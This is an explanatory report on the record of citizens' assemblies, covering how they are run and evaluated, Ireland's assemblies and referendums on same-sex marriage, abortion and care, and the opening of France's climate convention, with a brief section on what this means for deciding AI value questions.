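# The track record of citizens' assemblies on contested moral and policy questions

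## How citizens' assemblies work and how their record can be judged

A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people, usually between 50 and 200, chosen by lottery to spend several weekends learning about and discussing a public question and then vote on recommendations. It is one type of mini-public, a broader term for any group of ordinary people selected wholly or partly by lot to study and discuss a public question before giving a view. Governments have tended to use assemblies for questions that divided the country or were awkward for elected politicians, as Ireland did with abortion and France with climate policy and assisted dying. The members' recommendations are usually advisory. Their report goes to the commissioning body, which is the government, parliament, company or institute that set up the assembly and framed its question.

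### From the question to the report

Work on an assembly begins well before its members meet. The commissioning body sets the question, budget and schedule, and usually hires another organization to run the meetings. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) keeps a database of mini-publics commissioned by public authorities. Česnulaitytė's *Key trends* found that private firms specializing in public participation had run 37 percent of the cases up to late 2019, and non-profit organizations 29 percent. Chwalisz, also writing for the OECD, reports that about half the cases with known preparation times needed twelve weeks or more before the first meeting.

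The organizers then recruit members. Česnulaitytė's *Models of representative deliberative processes* describes the "civic lottery", the method that Canadian and Australian practitioners made standard. Organizers typically send 10,000 to 20,000 letters to a random part of the population, often signed by the commissioning authority, giving the purpose and the meeting dates. A second lottery then draws members from those who accept, using quotas so that the group matches the population on chosen traits, which is called stratified selection. Chwalisz lists gender, age, place of residence and some measure of income or education as the usual minimum, and adds that on some subjects the assembly will lack credibility unless the organizers also balance attitudes. Quotas can correct only for what the organizers measure. If the people who accept an invitation are more curious or more trusting than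 those who throw it away, the second lottery reproduces that skew, known as self-selection.

Members first learn about the issue from experts, interest groups and people affected by it, who present their views and take questions. An independent advisory group of researchers often puts together this program. Members can usually ask for further speakers, which is one reason the organizers spread the meetings over months. The members then discuss the issue, mostly at small tables, each with a neutral facilitator. They weigh the options and draft recommendations before everyone votes. Česnulaitytė says the most common rule is a majority vote, often with a minority report for views that lost. Pope, in *Why isn't everyone doing this?*, a newsletter account of a July 2026 webinar among practitioners, describes a supermajority as the norm, so the threshold appears to vary.

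After the vote, the commissioning body receives the report and, if it follows good practice, responds publicly. It seldom has a legal duty to do more. *What's in a Name?* (Unegbu and Dupont, 2026) traces several weaknesses of mini-publics to this uncertain legal status: they often remain one-off and consultative, with little influence on policy, and commissioning bodies can manipulate them.

### Juries, polls and the count of cases

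The literature also frequently discusses two smaller formats related to the assembly, the citizens' jury and the deliberative poll. A citizens' jury goes through the same phases as an assembly with fewer people in less time. In a deliberative poll, members answer a questionnaire, hear experts and talk in groups, and then answer the questionnaire again. The result is the shift in their answers, and they write no joint recommendations. A poll can still influence government decisions. In 2017 the South Korean government gave 471 people three days to consider whether work on two nuclear reactors should resume. They favored resuming, and the government complied. The averages below come from Česnulaitytė's two chapters.

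| | Citizens' assembly | Citizens' jury or panel | Deliberative poll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 90 | 34 | 226 |
| Meeting days | 18.8 | 4.1 | 1.6 |
| First to last meeting | 47 weeks | 5 weeks | consecutive days |
| Result | detailed joint recommendations | joint recommendations | opinions before and after |
| Cases to late 2019 | 6 | 115 | 14 |
| Average cost | €1.8 million | €67,000 | no data |

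Practitioners do not use these names consistently. British organizers began calling their juries "assemblies" after a run of citizens' juries around 2000 gave the word "jury" a poor reputation. The OECD reclassified five self-described assemblies as juries.

Ancient Athens filled most of its public offices by lot, but the modern forms of citizen panel chosen this way date from the 1970s. Ned Crosby devised the citizens' jury in the United States in 1971. In the same decade, Peter Dienel at the University of Wuppertal developed the planning cell, in which about two dozen people work for several days without facilitators. The Danish Board of Technology introduced the consensus conference, where a lay panel questions experts, in 1987, and James Fishkin introduced the deliberative poll in 1988. The first citizens' assembly met in British Columbia in 2004 to propose a new electoral system, a matter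 in which sitting politicians had a stake. Its proposal fell short of the 60 percent it needed in a referendum. Use of mini-publics has grown steadily since about 2011. The OECD counted 716 of them in 28 member countries between 1979 and 2023, with more than 80,000 randomly selected members.

Nobody has a reliable count of assemblies for 2026. Pope calls the "1,000 assemblies" in his webinar's title a guess. A count by the University of Wuppertal and the association Mehr Demokratie, summarized in *2025 review* (2026), found that in Germany alone 58 mini-publics started or finished in 2025 and more than 400 have taken place to date. The German figure peaked at 76 in 2022, above the OECD's highest annual total for all 28 countries together (62, in 2021), so the two counts clearly measure different things.

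The big totals are also of little use for judging how assemblies handle contested moral questions. Most of the cases are juries, panels and other short formats, and up to 2019 the most common subject was urban planning, followed by health and the environment. Only a handful of long assemblies have dealt with matters like abortion or assisted dying.

### Why the record bears on AI

Developers of AI systems, and the governments that regulate them, face the same sort of question. Suppose a woman with a terminal illness, in a country where assisted dying is legal, asks a chatbot to help her decide whether to request it. The system could lay out the arguments on each side, urge her to see a palliative-care doctor first, or decline to discuss the subject. Medical and legal facts rule out some replies, but they do not determine which of these three is best, because people who agree on all the facts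 still disagree about what a dying person is owed. This is an AI value question, meaning one about how an AI system should behave that facts alone do not settle. The company that releases the system has to answer it, whether or not it consults anyone. Some researchers and developers have proposed putting such questions to mini-publics, and a few panels on AI have already met. How much weight their answers deserve depends partly on how well mini-publics have handled the older disputes.

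### Four tests

An assembly can be judged on the quality of its deliberation, its representativeness, its independence from organizers and experts, and its effect on decisions. The OECD's *Evaluation Guidelines for Representative Deliberative Processes* group the criteria slightly differently, into the integrity of the design, the members' experience of deliberating, and the pathways to impact. Independence should be judged separately because a commissioning body can steer a process that appears well run at every step.

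The quality of deliberation depends on whether members give reasons, respond to one another, show respect and take in the evidence. Researchers code recordings and transcripts for this, which shows who spoke and how, but not whether a good argument changed anyone's mind. They also use questionnaires to ask members for their own impressions, but people who have given up several weekends for an assembly may rate it generously. A shift in answers between two questionnaires could come from the discussion, the speakers or that month's news. An experiment can separate these causes by randomly assigning people to discuss or not, but its sessions are usually short and nothing is at stake.

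The evidence on representativeness comes from recruitment data, which show how many people the organizers invited, who accepted, who dropped out, and how the members compare with the census. These data cannot show a skew on traits that nobody recorded. A perfect lottery can also produce a skewed group by chance. If exactly half of a population holds some view, the share among 100 randomly drawn members will be off by ten or more percentage points about one time in twenty. Quotas reduce that error only to the extent that the view correlates with age, region or the other traits the organizers balance.

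Independence is the hardest of the four to observe, because the important choices (the wording of the question, the list of speakers, the options on the ballot) are mostly made without members present. *Gatekeepers or Guardians?*, an essay comparing successive Irish assemblies, therefore argues that any judgment of integrity must cover what happened before the members first met and after they went home. Case histories built on interviews and documents can show who made which choice, but not what the same members would have recommended if they had been asked a different question or heard different experts.

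An auditor can assess an assembly's effect on decisions by comparing its recommendations with later laws, but a match alone proves little. A government may adopt only what it already meant to do and drop the rest, and the audit will still record this cherry-picking as a success. *The Consequences of Deliberative Minipublics* (Jacquet and van der Does, 2020) therefore separates agreement between recommendations and policy from consideration, which is whether officials, parliaments or the media took up the recommendations before a decision was made. Opinion surveys can show whether people outside the assembly accept its result, which audits miss, although answers about a hypothetical assembly are weak evidence of how voters would treat a real one.

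The tests can also conflict. Pope reports that practitioners at the webinar now believe the chance of changing policy depends mostly on the topic and on how engaged decision-makers are. Involving politicians more closely may well increase an assembly's influence, but it also gives them more chances to steer the process.

### A good procedure and a correct answer

An assembly could pass all four tests and still be wrong. A criminal verdict concerns a matter of fact, and new evidence sometimes shows that a conviction was mistaken, so lawyers can learn which procedures lead to errors. No comparable evidence emerges later to settle whether abortion is permissible. A referendum that agrees with an assembly doesn't settle it either, because it shows only that voters shared the members' view, and both could be mistaken.

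Condorcet's jury theorem, a well-known mathematical argument for trusting majorities, cannot show that an assembly judged a moral question correctly. Suppose that each of 99 members has a probability *p* of judging correctly, independently of the others. If *p* is 55 percent, the chance that a majority of at least 50 is right is about 84 percent. If *p* is 45 percent, that chance is only about 16 percent, because majority voting amplifies error when each member is more likely to be wrong than right. Finding out which case applies would require scoring people's moral judgments against an answer key, and none exists. Members who spend months talking to each other also do not judge independently, as the theorem assumes. Learning may well raise *p* for the factual parts of a question, which researchers can check by testing members' knowledge before and after. It is plausible that knowing the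 facts better improves moral judgment, but knowledge tests do not measure whether it does.

Another response is to deny that any correct answer exists apart from the procedure. On this view, which the philosopher John Rawls called pure procedural justice, a fair process makes its outcome right, whatever it is, just as fair bets make the winnings fair. But different fair procedures can produce different outcomes. In *The New Mathematics of Democracy*, Flanigan and Volić (2026) construct an election with eleven voters and four options in which three respectable ways of counting the same ranked ballots produce three different winners. Option A beats every rival in head-to-head contests, B wins when rankings earn points, and C wins when the count eliminates the weakest option each round. When an assembly ranks several options, its result can likewise depend on which counting rule someone chooses.

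A sound procedure can correct factual mistakes, introduce arguments that members had not heard, and make it harder for an interested party to improperly influence the result. Losing a fair vote does not show a member who believes that abortion kills a person that she is wrong, but the fairness of the process may give her a reason to live with the outcome. She would not have that reason if the organizers had rigged the speakers' list.

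### Who studies assemblies, and under what conditions

Researchers have written far more about successful cases than about others. In *The failure to examine failures in democratic innovation*, Spada and Ryan found 151 empirical articles on deliberation in ten years of seven political science journals. Of these, 64 percent were about best practices, and only seven dealt with cases that their own authors regarded as failures. None of the seven appeared in the five top-ranked journals. Spada and Ryan's exact shares are uncertain because one of them did the coding, without blinding, but the imbalance is too large to be explained by coding error. Jacquet and van der Does name the Irish assemblies among the famous, positive examples that political scientists study often. The literature also concentrates on Europe. Unegbu and Dupont reviewed 43 empirical studies of how mini-publics become permanent,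 of which 31 concerned continental Europe or Europe in general and another five concerned the United Kingdom.

According to the OECD's *Conducting an evaluation*, 67 percent of evaluation practice in its 2020 data consisted of members' own reports, 17 percent was academic analysis and 7 percent was independent evaluation. Spada and Ryan attribute part of this pattern to the market in which organizers work. Firms and non-profits need good reviews to win the next contract, political opponents can use any criticism to stop a project, and academics who join an organizer's research board increasingly have to sign confidentiality agreements. The pressure need not involve bad faith. The researchers who followed the Irish assembly of 2016–18 acknowledged that the organizers' first duty was to make the process work, which restricted the questions researchers could ask members and sometimes the wording.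 Criticism from researchers in that position probably deserves more weight than their praise.

Outsiders can seldom recheck published findings on citizens' assemblies. Muradova, Ryan and colleagues (2025), in *Opening Up?*, coded 1,099 empirical articles on democratic innovations published up to mid-2021. Fewer than 1 percent were replications, about 3.5 percent had full data available, and none had hypotheses registered in advance. The sample includes research on referendums and participatory budgeting as well as mini-publics, so the figures describe the wider field more than assembly research itself.

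Evidence is also weaker for effects that are long-term or reach beyond an assembly's members. Of the 212 publications on consequences that Jacquet and van der Does reviewed, only 13 looked at lasting changes in how policy gets made, which are much harder to study than members' answers to a questionnaire on the last day. In a separate review of 60 studies on longer-term effects on members and effects on outsiders, van der Does and Jacquet judged the evidence for most such effects tentative. By contrast, *Impacts of Citizens' Assemblies*, a summary of 66 studies by People Powered, an organization that promotes participatory democracy, finds "consistent evidence of positive spillover effects" on people who only hear about an assembly. Some of the difference may come from newer research, since the academic review stops at 2018. But People Powered required only three supporting studies per finding,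 a standard that is not hard to meet in a literature that so rarely publishes failures.

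## Ireland: marriage, abortion and the referendums that failed

Ireland can change its constitution only by referendum, so when an Irish mini-public recommends an amendment and the government agrees, voters decide whether to adopt it. Most assemblies never face a check this hard. Voters approved the two best-known proposals, on same-sex marriage in 2015 and abortion in 2018, by wide margins, but rejected three others by even wider margins.

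### The Constitutional Convention and the votes of 2015

In July 2012 the Oireachtas, the Irish parliament, called a Convention on the Constitution with 100 members: an independent chair, 33 politicians, and 66 citizens picked at random from the electoral register. Its mandate listed eight matters, including the voting age, blasphemy, same-sex marriage and the constitution's clause on women in the home, and allowed members to add others later. The government promised to answer each recommendation within four months. According to the Convention on the Constitution's *Conclusions and final recommendations* (2014), meetings lasted a day and a half. Members heard experts and campaigners, discussed the matter at tables of four citizens and two politicians, and voted on the Sunday.

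The Convention considered same-sex marriage on the weekend of 13–14 April 2013. It had received 1,077 submissions on the subject, according to a minister's speech published by MerrionStreet, the government's news site. I-CONnect, a blog on constitutional law, reported at the time that 79 members voted in favor, 19 voted against and one gave no opinion. Members then voted 78 to 17 for a "directive" amendment, which would require the State to provide for same-sex marriage, over a "permissive" one, which would allow parliament to do so.

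In May 2015 the government asked voters to add a sentence to the constitution allowing two people to marry "without distinction as to their sex". Voters approved the change by 1,201,607 to 734,300, or 62 percent to 38, on a turnout of just over 60 percent, according to the Referendum Commission's *Referendum on the Thirty-fourth Amendment of the Constitution (Marriage Equality) Bill 2015*.

On the same day, voters decided a second proposal from the Convention. The Oireachtas had asked the Convention whether to shorten the president's term. Members said no, but recommended letting younger people stand for the presidency. The government proposed lowering the minimum age from 35 to 21, and voters rejected this by 73 percent to 27. The Convention had backed both proposals, so a mini-public's endorsement was clearly not enough to win a referendum. Campaigners had spent years arguing for same-sex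 marriage, while hardly anyone had argued for younger presidents. Some later accounts omit the defeat. Carnegie UK's *Citizens' Assembly of Ireland*, a case study published in July 2026, mentions that two of the Convention's proposals went to a vote in May 2015 but gives the result of only one.

The Convention made 38 recommendations, at least 18 of which required constitutional change. By March 2014 the government had agreed to three referendums, but the one on lowering the voting age to 16 did not go ahead. In their feedback, several members thought that yes-or-no questions such as same-sex marriage worked better than open-ended ones, and they seemed to struggle most with two broad topics they had chosen themselves, parliamentary reform and economic and social rights.

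At their last meeting, members could each name up to five other constitutional issues for the government, parliament or a future convention to consider. Just over half chose environmental protection, while only 15 percent chose abortion.

### Why abortion went to an assembly

In 1983, Irish voters approved the Eighth Amendment, which added Article 40.3.3 to the constitution. The article committed the State to defend the right to life of the unborn, with "due regard to the equal right to life of the mother" (quoted in full in Carolan, 2017, *Considering the First Phase of Ireland's Citizen Assembly*). In practice it banned abortion in almost all circumstances. The IACL-AIDC Blog's *Shaping Public Debate* (2018) traces the few exceptions. The courts held that a pregnant girl who was suicidal could have an abortion in Ireland. In 1992 voters protected the freedom to travel abroad for an abortion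 and to obtain information about one. An act of 2013 set out a procedure for doctors to apply the courts' test.

By 2016 the government was under pressure to liberalize abortion law. Farrell, Suiter and Harris (2018), in *'Systematizing' constitutional deliberation*, point to demands from the United Nations Human Rights Committee and to opinion polls that showed strong support for a more liberal law. Fine Gael, which led the government, had promised a citizens' assembly in its manifesto. After the election it also needed the support of Katherine Zappone, an independent member of parliament who made abortion a condition of joining the coalition. *The Citizens' Assembly and the Disciplining of Activist Demands* (IACL-AIDC Blog, 2018), a skeptical essay on the assembly, treats her insistence as the main reason the government committed to one.

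The new assembly had no politicians. Farrell and colleagues, who led the official research on it, think this was probably because many politicians preferred to avoid the issue of abortion. The assembly consisted of 99 citizens and a chair, the Supreme Court judge Mary Laffoy. The polling firm RED C recruited the citizens door to door, with quotas for sex, age, social class and region but none for views on abortion. A breach of the recruitment rules came to light in early 2018, but it involved seven people recruited later and a topic other than abortion.

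### What the members heard

The assembly spent five weekends on the Eighth Amendment between November 2016 and April 2017. A summary the Citizens' Assembly (2017) prepared for its members lists everyone who spoke at the first four weekends. The opening weekend covered the history of the law, how doctors applied the 2013 act, and the services available to women in a crisis pregnancy. It ended with an introduction to ethical reasoning that deliberately left out abortion.

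Members then told the organizers what else they wanted to know, and their requests shaped much of the program that followed. Over the second and third weekends they heard from doctors and lawyers on fetal abnormalities and rape and, at their own request, learned about abortion in other countries, particularly the United Kingdom. Two sessions paired opposing ethicists. In the first, on the moral status of the fetus, Helen Watt argued the pro-life case and Bobbie Farsides the pro-choice case. A month later, Dónal O'Mathúna and Joan McCarthy did the same on reproductive autonomy. The public sent in more than 13,000 submissions, too many to expect 99 volunteers to read, so the organizers gave members a random sample of 300 to discuss.

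At the fourth weekend, a barrister explained the legal consequences of keeping, repealing or amending the article. Members listened to recordings of six women it had directly affected, then heard from 17 organizations, each of which had ten minutes followed by questions. Based on their known positions, eight of the organizations opposed abortion, including the Pro Life Campaign and the Catholic bishops, and eight wanted the law liberalized, including Amnesty International and the Irish Family Planning Association. The other, the Church of Ireland, held a position somewhere in between.

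Laffoy had planned to finish in four weekends. In a statement to the parliamentary committee that later considered the report, she said that by January she had decided the law was too complex for members to vote in a rushed half-day, so she gave a whole weekend to the ballot papers (Houses of the Oireachtas, 2017). The Convention had handled this stage more roughly. In its last session on each topic, the chair asked members to say "yes" or "no" to the ballot wording and called for a show of hands only if someone audibly objected. According to a Citizens' Assembly note on these arrangements, lack of time limited how far the chair could take up members' suggestions.

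### How the ballots divided the question

Members had proposed in March what the ballots should cover. Laffoy, her expert advisers and a steering group that included members then drafted a series of ballot papers, with the result of each vote determining the next ballot. Members discussed every draft at their tables, questioned the organizers in public session, and could have the wording changed before they voted in secret. The Citizens' Assembly published the vote count for each ballot.

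Ballot 1 asked whether Article 40.3.3 should be "retained in full or not retained in full". The Citizens' Assembly stated on the ballot paper that a majority for keeping it in full would end the process. Members voted 79 to 12 (87 percent) against keeping it in full. Members who would have allowed abortion only for fatal abnormalities and members who wanted no restrictions both had reason to vote this way.

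In Ballot 2, members voted by 50 to 39 (56 percent) to replace or amend the article rather than delete it and put nothing in its place.

In Ballot 3, members then voted on what kind of provision should replace it. One option was a clause explicitly authorizing parliament to legislate on abortion, any rights of the unborn and any rights of the pregnant woman. The other, as The Journal reported from the meeting, was a clause that dealt with those matters directly in the constitution. After revising the draft wording, members chose the first option by 51 votes to 38 (57 percent).

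The order of these votes may have mattered. The 12 members who had wanted to keep the article could still vote in Ballot 2, where that was no longer an option, and they presumably preferred an amended article to none. If all 12 voted that way, deletion would have won by 39 to 38 without them. The ballot was secret, so nobody can check how they voted.

The day after settling the constitutional question, members voted in Ballot 4B on which reasons, if any, should make abortion lawful, and up to what stage of pregnancy. The table gives the share who would allow it for each reason.

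| Reason | Share in favor |
|---|---|
| Real and substantial physical risk to the woman's life | 99% |
| Real and substantial risk to her life by suicide | 95% |
| Serious risk to her physical health | 93% |
| Serious risk to her health | 91% |
| Serious risk to her mental health | 90% |
| Pregnancy as a result of rape | 89% |
| Fetal abnormality likely to cause death before or shortly after birth | 89% |
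| Significant fetal abnormality not likely to cause death | 80% |
| Risk to her physical health | 79% |
| Risk to her mental health | 78% |
| Risk to her health | 78% |
| Socio-economic reasons | 72% |
| No restriction as to reason | 64% |

The law already allowed abortion for the first two reasons, so even a member who wanted to keep the Eighth Amendment could vote for them. Support then falls as the reasons become less grave, but stays above half for every reason on the list.

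The 64 percent in the last row includes members who favoured different time limits. Of the members who would allow abortion without restriction as to reason, 48 percent set a limit of 12 weeks, 44 percent set one of 22 weeks, and 8 percent wanted no limit. Of everyone who voted on this item, 64 percent would therefore allow abortion on request to at least 12 weeks, but only about 33 percent to 22 weeks or beyond. The vote amounts to a majority for 12 weeks, although members never voted on that limit by itself.

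Members voted on what the constitution should contain, who should decide the rest, and which abortions the law should permit. They could vote on each of these without a settled theory of moral status. The ballots did not include the questions of whether a fetus has a right to life or how to weigh such a right against the woman's, on which members had heard two ethicists disagree. Still, Laffoy (2017), in *Closing Speech by Chairperson, Ms. Justice Mary Laffoy*, acknowledged moments of tension over the weekend and thought it reasonable that members had parsed every sentence. She promised the minority that the report would record their votes too.

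### From the assembly to the law

The report went to a committee of both houses of parliament, which began public hearings in September 2017. The committee accepted the result of Ballot 1 by 15 votes to 3, with two abstentions, according to The Irish Times' *Eighth Amendment committee accepts Citizens' Assembly vote*. But in December it recommended deleting the article without a replacement, the option that had lost Ballot 2. *Eighth Amendment Committee Vote in Favour of Repeal* (Murphy, 2017) gives the vote as 14 to 6, with the chair abstaining. Three members who opposed abortion refused to sign the final report and published their own, in which they criticized the committee's process and findings.

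The committee was also more restrictive than the assembly on one substantial point, abortion for an abnormality that is not likely to be fatal. Four-fifths of the assembly had voted to allow it. The committee's recommendations, listed in the Houses of the Oireachtas' *Article 40.3.3 should be repealed simpliciter* (2017), exclude it, though they include abortion on request up to 12 weeks through general practitioners.

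On the constitution, the government returned to the assembly's approach of replacing the article, as the Hansard Society's *Bridging representative and direct democracy* points out. The new clause let parliament regulate abortion by law but, unlike the assembly's version, did not mention rights of the unborn or of the woman. On the legislation, the government mostly followed the committee, and it published an outline of the planned law before the vote, so voters had a fair idea of what to expect.

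| | Assembly, April 2017 | Committee, December 2017 | Amendment and act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 40.3.3 | replace with a power to legislate | delete | replace with a power to legislate |
| Abortion on request | 64% in favor, split over the time limit | to 12 weeks | to 12 weeks, after a three-day wait |
| Risk to health | lawful even if not serious | lawful | lawful if the harm would be serious |
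| Rape | a separate reason | no separate reason | no separate reason |
| Fatal abnormality | lawful | lawful, no time limit | lawful, no time limit |
| Non-fatal abnormality | lawful | not lawful as a separate reason | not lawful as a separate reason |

On 25 May 2018, 66 percent of voters approved the amendment, on a turnout of 64 percent. Every constituency except Donegal voted in favor (Palese 2018, *The Irish abortion referendum*).

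Quill's doctoral thesis, *Citizen-led Constitutional Reform* (2025), is the most detailed study of how the assembly's work passed through parliament, and draws on interviews with members of the committee. Quill found that the committee built on the assembly's work and examined subjects the citizens had not had the chance to explore fully. Three subjects were important in uniting politicians behind a proposal: rape law, abortion pills and fatal fetal abnormalities. Nearly nine in ten assembly members wanted rape to be a lawful reason for abortion, but a law that names rape as a reason has to specify who must be satisfied that a rape took place. Allowing abortion in the first 12 weeks without asking for reasons avoids this problem for most women, so the assembly's position on rape could lead the committee to that rule.

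Quill also found that the assembly made committee members more confident about pursuing a liberal law and helped them feel that doing so was legitimate. This finding relies more on the politicians' own accounts than the first does, and politicians who supported a popular reform have an incentive to describe it afterwards as the people's idea. Still, a committee that only wanted political cover would have had little reason to depart from the citizens' recommendations, as this one did in both directions.

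### The complaints about balance

Anti-abortion campaigners rejected the assembly's report as soon as it appeared. The Pro Life Campaign called the exercise a farce and accused it of dropping even a pretense of balance, according to Newstalk's *Citizens Assembly report on Eighth Amendment delivered to government*. In *Citizens' Assembly recommends unrestricted abortion in Ireland*, the British anti-abortion group SPUC drew attention to two of the assembly's speakers: Patricia Lohr, medical director of the British Pregnancy Advisory Service, a large abortion provider that also campaigns for access to abortion, and Gilda Sedgh of the Guttmacher Institute, an American research organization that supports abortion rights.

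Laffoy answered the critics at the committee's first public session, which Duffy covered live in *'Fair, balanced, impartial': Chair defends Citizens' Assembly at Oireachtas abortion committee*. She said that, apart from the paired ethicists, she had chosen each expert for relevant knowledge and the ability to present facts impartially. She also dismissed claims about some of the people who had taken part, according to Ó Cionnaith in *Citizens' assembly conclusions 'fair, balanced and neutral' says chair*. She claimed only that the members were as representative as a sample of 99 people could be.

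Her case is good for the day the organizations spoke, when each side had eight, and for the ethics sessions, when each side had the same number of speakers. It is weaker for the sessions that the organizers presented as neutral. Members had asked to hear about Britain and the rest of the world, but the organizers chose who would speak on those topics. A doctor from an abortion provider can describe methods and care accurately and still leave a different impression from a doctor who objects to performing abortions. The recordings of the six women may also have tilted the program somewhat. Their pregnancies ended in different ways, but each woman felt that the amendment had affected her decisions, and people who feel affected by a restriction are probably more likely than others to resent it. Members heard the opposite experience the next day from Women Hurt, a group for women who regret their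 abortions, but the group spoke as one of the 17 organizations, not in a separate session for personal testimony.

Carolan, who had given the opening lecture on the history of the law, said the assembly's outcome surprised commentators. The referendum makes it hard to believe some critics' view that this surprise was a sign that something had gone wrong. Two-thirds of voters, nearly all of whom had seen none of the presentations, backed an amendment that they knew would lead to abortion on request up to 12 weeks, and 64 percent of assembly members had supported that much. SPUC's headline about "unrestricted abortion" overstated what members wanted, since only about 5 percent of them would have allowed abortion on request with no time limit. The referendum result does not rule out a biased program, however, because such a program could have pushed members toward a view they would have reached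 anyway.

### The defeats of March 2024

The constitution's clause on women in the home, Article 41.2, took much longer to reach voters. It recognizes that "by her life within the home, woman gives to the State a support" essential to the common good, and commits the State to try to ensure that economic necessity does not force mothers to go out to work. The Convention recommended in 2013 that the clause cover carers of either sex, in the home and beyond it, and that the State give them "a reasonable level of support". The government responded by setting up task forces. A later justice minister, Charlie Flanagan, sought a referendum on simply removing the article.

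A second mini-public, the Citizens' Assembly on Gender Equality, then considered the clause. It met in 2020 and 2021, with 99 citizens and Catherine Day as chair. Irish Legal News' *Citizens' Assembly calls for constitutional reference to 'women's life within the home'* reported that a majority wanted the clause deleted. Members recommended replacing it with gender-neutral wording that obliged the State to take reasonable measures to support care in the home and the wider community. They also recommended that the constitution extend its protection of the family beyond families based on marriage. In 2022 a parliamentary committee drafted amendments close to these proposals.

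The government's amendments differed from those the assembly had recommended. Its care amendment would have deleted Article 41.2 and recognized the care that members of a family give one another, which the State would "strive to support". It omitted the assembly's obligation on the State to take reasonable measures, as well as any mention of care in the wider community. Some disability campaigners opposed the amendment because they thought it treated care as a job for relatives. A separate amendment would have extended the constitutional definition of the family to "other durable relationships", a phrase the assembly had not used. Opponents repeatedly asked what it would cover.

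Voters rejected both amendments on 8 March 2024, with 67.7 percent against the family amendment and 73.9 percent against the care amendment, the highest "no" share in any Irish referendum. Turnout was about 44 percent, 20 points lower than for the abortion vote.

Supporters of citizens' assemblies can reasonably say that voters never got to judge what the assembly had proposed. But Ireland's other referendums do not show that a government wins when it follows its assembly and loses when it does not. The proposal to allow younger presidential candidates came directly from the Convention and lost almost as badly. The act that followed the abortion referendum departed from the assembly's recommendations on several points, but the government had announced these changes in advance and voters still approved the amendment. No one knows how the assembly's own text on care would have fared. A stronger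 duty on the State might have won over the disability campaigners but alarmed voters worried about the cost.

The delay between the assemblies' votes and the referendums may also have played some part. The abortion referendum took place thirteen months after the assembly's votes on the issue, while the defeats came nearly three years after the gender equality assembly's votes. By then, a proposal that members had discussed in detail was, to most voters, an unfamiliar text put forward by the government.

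### The assembly on drug use

The most recent national assembly met in 2023 to consider drug use. Unlike the other questions, this one needed no referendum. Members recommended what they called a comprehensive health-led response to people caught with drugs for personal use. Possession would remain illegal, but the State would first offer these people treatment and other health services, and would reduce or even remove the risk of a criminal conviction.

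Like the abortion proposal, the proposal on drugs went to a special committee of parliament. In an interim report in October 2024, the committee went further than the citizens and called on parliament to decriminalize possession for personal use. A general election the next month ended the committee's work before parliament had legislated, and the new parliament set up another committee on the subject. On abortion, the government had a coalition partner to satisfy and faced criticism from an international body, and it held a referendum within a year of receiving the report. There was no such pressure to act on the drugs recommendation, although it could have become law by an ordinary vote in parliament. In August 2026, the Citizens' Assembly website listed six past assemblies and none in session.

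### Would the law have changed anyway?

Admirers of the abortion assembly credit it with making the referendum possible. Palese, writing for the Electoral Reform Society four days after the vote, argued that it had helped to break years of political deadlock. The timing fits this view. Politicians had avoided the question for decades, but a year after the assembly reported, they had agreed on a proposal and voters had passed it.

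The sequence is equally consistent with a less flattering account, in which public support for change came before the assembly. The IACL-AIDC Blog essay cites an exit poll from the referendum and a 2016 Amnesty poll to argue that there was at least some popular will for change well before the assembly, and questions what purpose the assembly then served. Farrell and colleagues, who are much more sympathetic to the assembly, agree that polls already showed support for liberalization and say that the government was "forced to act". The same doubt applies to marriage, since I-CONnect was already describing the recognition of same-sex marriage in Ireland as seemingly inevitable when the Convention voted in April 2013.

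The strongest evidence that the assembly made a difference is in the content of the law. Before it met, much of the public argument concerned hard cases such as rape and fatal abnormality. The assembly backed abortion on request by a 64 percent vote and sent that recommendation to a parliamentary committee, and Quill's interviews suggest that this made politicians bolder. But those politicians cannot know what they would have done without it. If the government had gone straight to a referendum, it might have offered voters a narrow exception for rape and fatal abnormality, or it might have read the same polls, consulted the same doctors and lawyers, and still arrived at a 12-week limit.

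## France: the conventions on climate and on assisted dying

In France, citizens' assemblies are called citizens' conventions. The country did not hold a referendum on the proposals of either of its two best-known conventions, so their fate depended on the president, the government and parliament. The Citizens' Convention for Climate met in 2019–20 and made 149 proposals, on subjects ranging from home insulation to criminal law. The convention on the end of life met in 2022–23 and dealt mainly with whether the law should let doctors help people die.

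### The yellow vests and a promise

The climate convention grew out of the yellow-vest protests that began in November 2018. The government was planning to raise the carbon tax, which raises the price of fuel in proportion to the carbon dioxide it releases. It had also lowered the speed limit on many rural roads from 90 to 80 km/h and cut taxes for the rich. Protesters occupied roundabouts, demonstrated every Saturday, and dominated the news for nearly six months. President Emmanuel Macron first responded with a "Grand National Debate" of about 10,000 local meetings. In April 2019, he announced a citizens' assembly on climate, which a group of activists had called for.

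*"Co-construction" in deliberative democracy* (Giraudet, Apouey and colleagues, 2022) gives the fullest account of what followed. Giraudet, Apouey and their colleagues were among 30 social scientists who observed the sessions with the organizers' permission and surveyed the members. In his letter of July 2019, the prime minister asked the convention for measures to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40 percent by 2030, compared with 1990, "in a spirit of social justice". The last phrase was meant to avoid another tax that poorer drivers would find unfair.

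Macron promised to submit the members' proposals "without filter" to a referendum, to parliament, or to the ministers who could enact them by regulation. In return, he wanted texts that were ready to become law, so the convention had its own committee of lawyers to turn members' ideas into draft articles. This was part of what the French call co-construction, in which experts and organizers help members write their proposals.

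The promise was ambiguous from the start. A president can send parliament a proposal exactly as citizens wrote it, but he cannot make parliament pass it. Convention members could reasonably expect him to submit their proposals unchanged, and some evidently hoped he would also get them passed.

### Seven sessions and 44 votes

The 150 members were supposed to meet for six long weekends between October 2019 and February 2020. A transport strike delayed the fourth session. Members asked for and got a seventh, which the first Covid-19 lockdown delayed until June 2020. The convention therefore lasted nine months instead of four, and its cost rose from a planned €4.5 million to €6.7 million. Members received €84 a day.

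The organizers assigned members at random to five working groups, on housing, transport, food, consumption, and work and production. The groups questioned experts and drafted measures. Between sessions, technical and legal advisers reworked the drafts, which the groups then revised. All five themes concerned how people use energy, so the convention hardly discussed how France generates it, particularly the future of nuclear power.

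In June, the whole convention voted on 150 measures grouped into 44 blocks, the largest of which contained 13. Members rejected only one block, a proposal to shorten the working week from 35 to 28 hours, which many of them thought unrealistic. The other 43 all passed with at least 85 percent of the vote, except a proposal to lower the motorway speed limit from 130 to 110 km/h, which received 60 percent. Opponents of each of these two proposals argued that the convention would lose its credibility with the public by adopting it.

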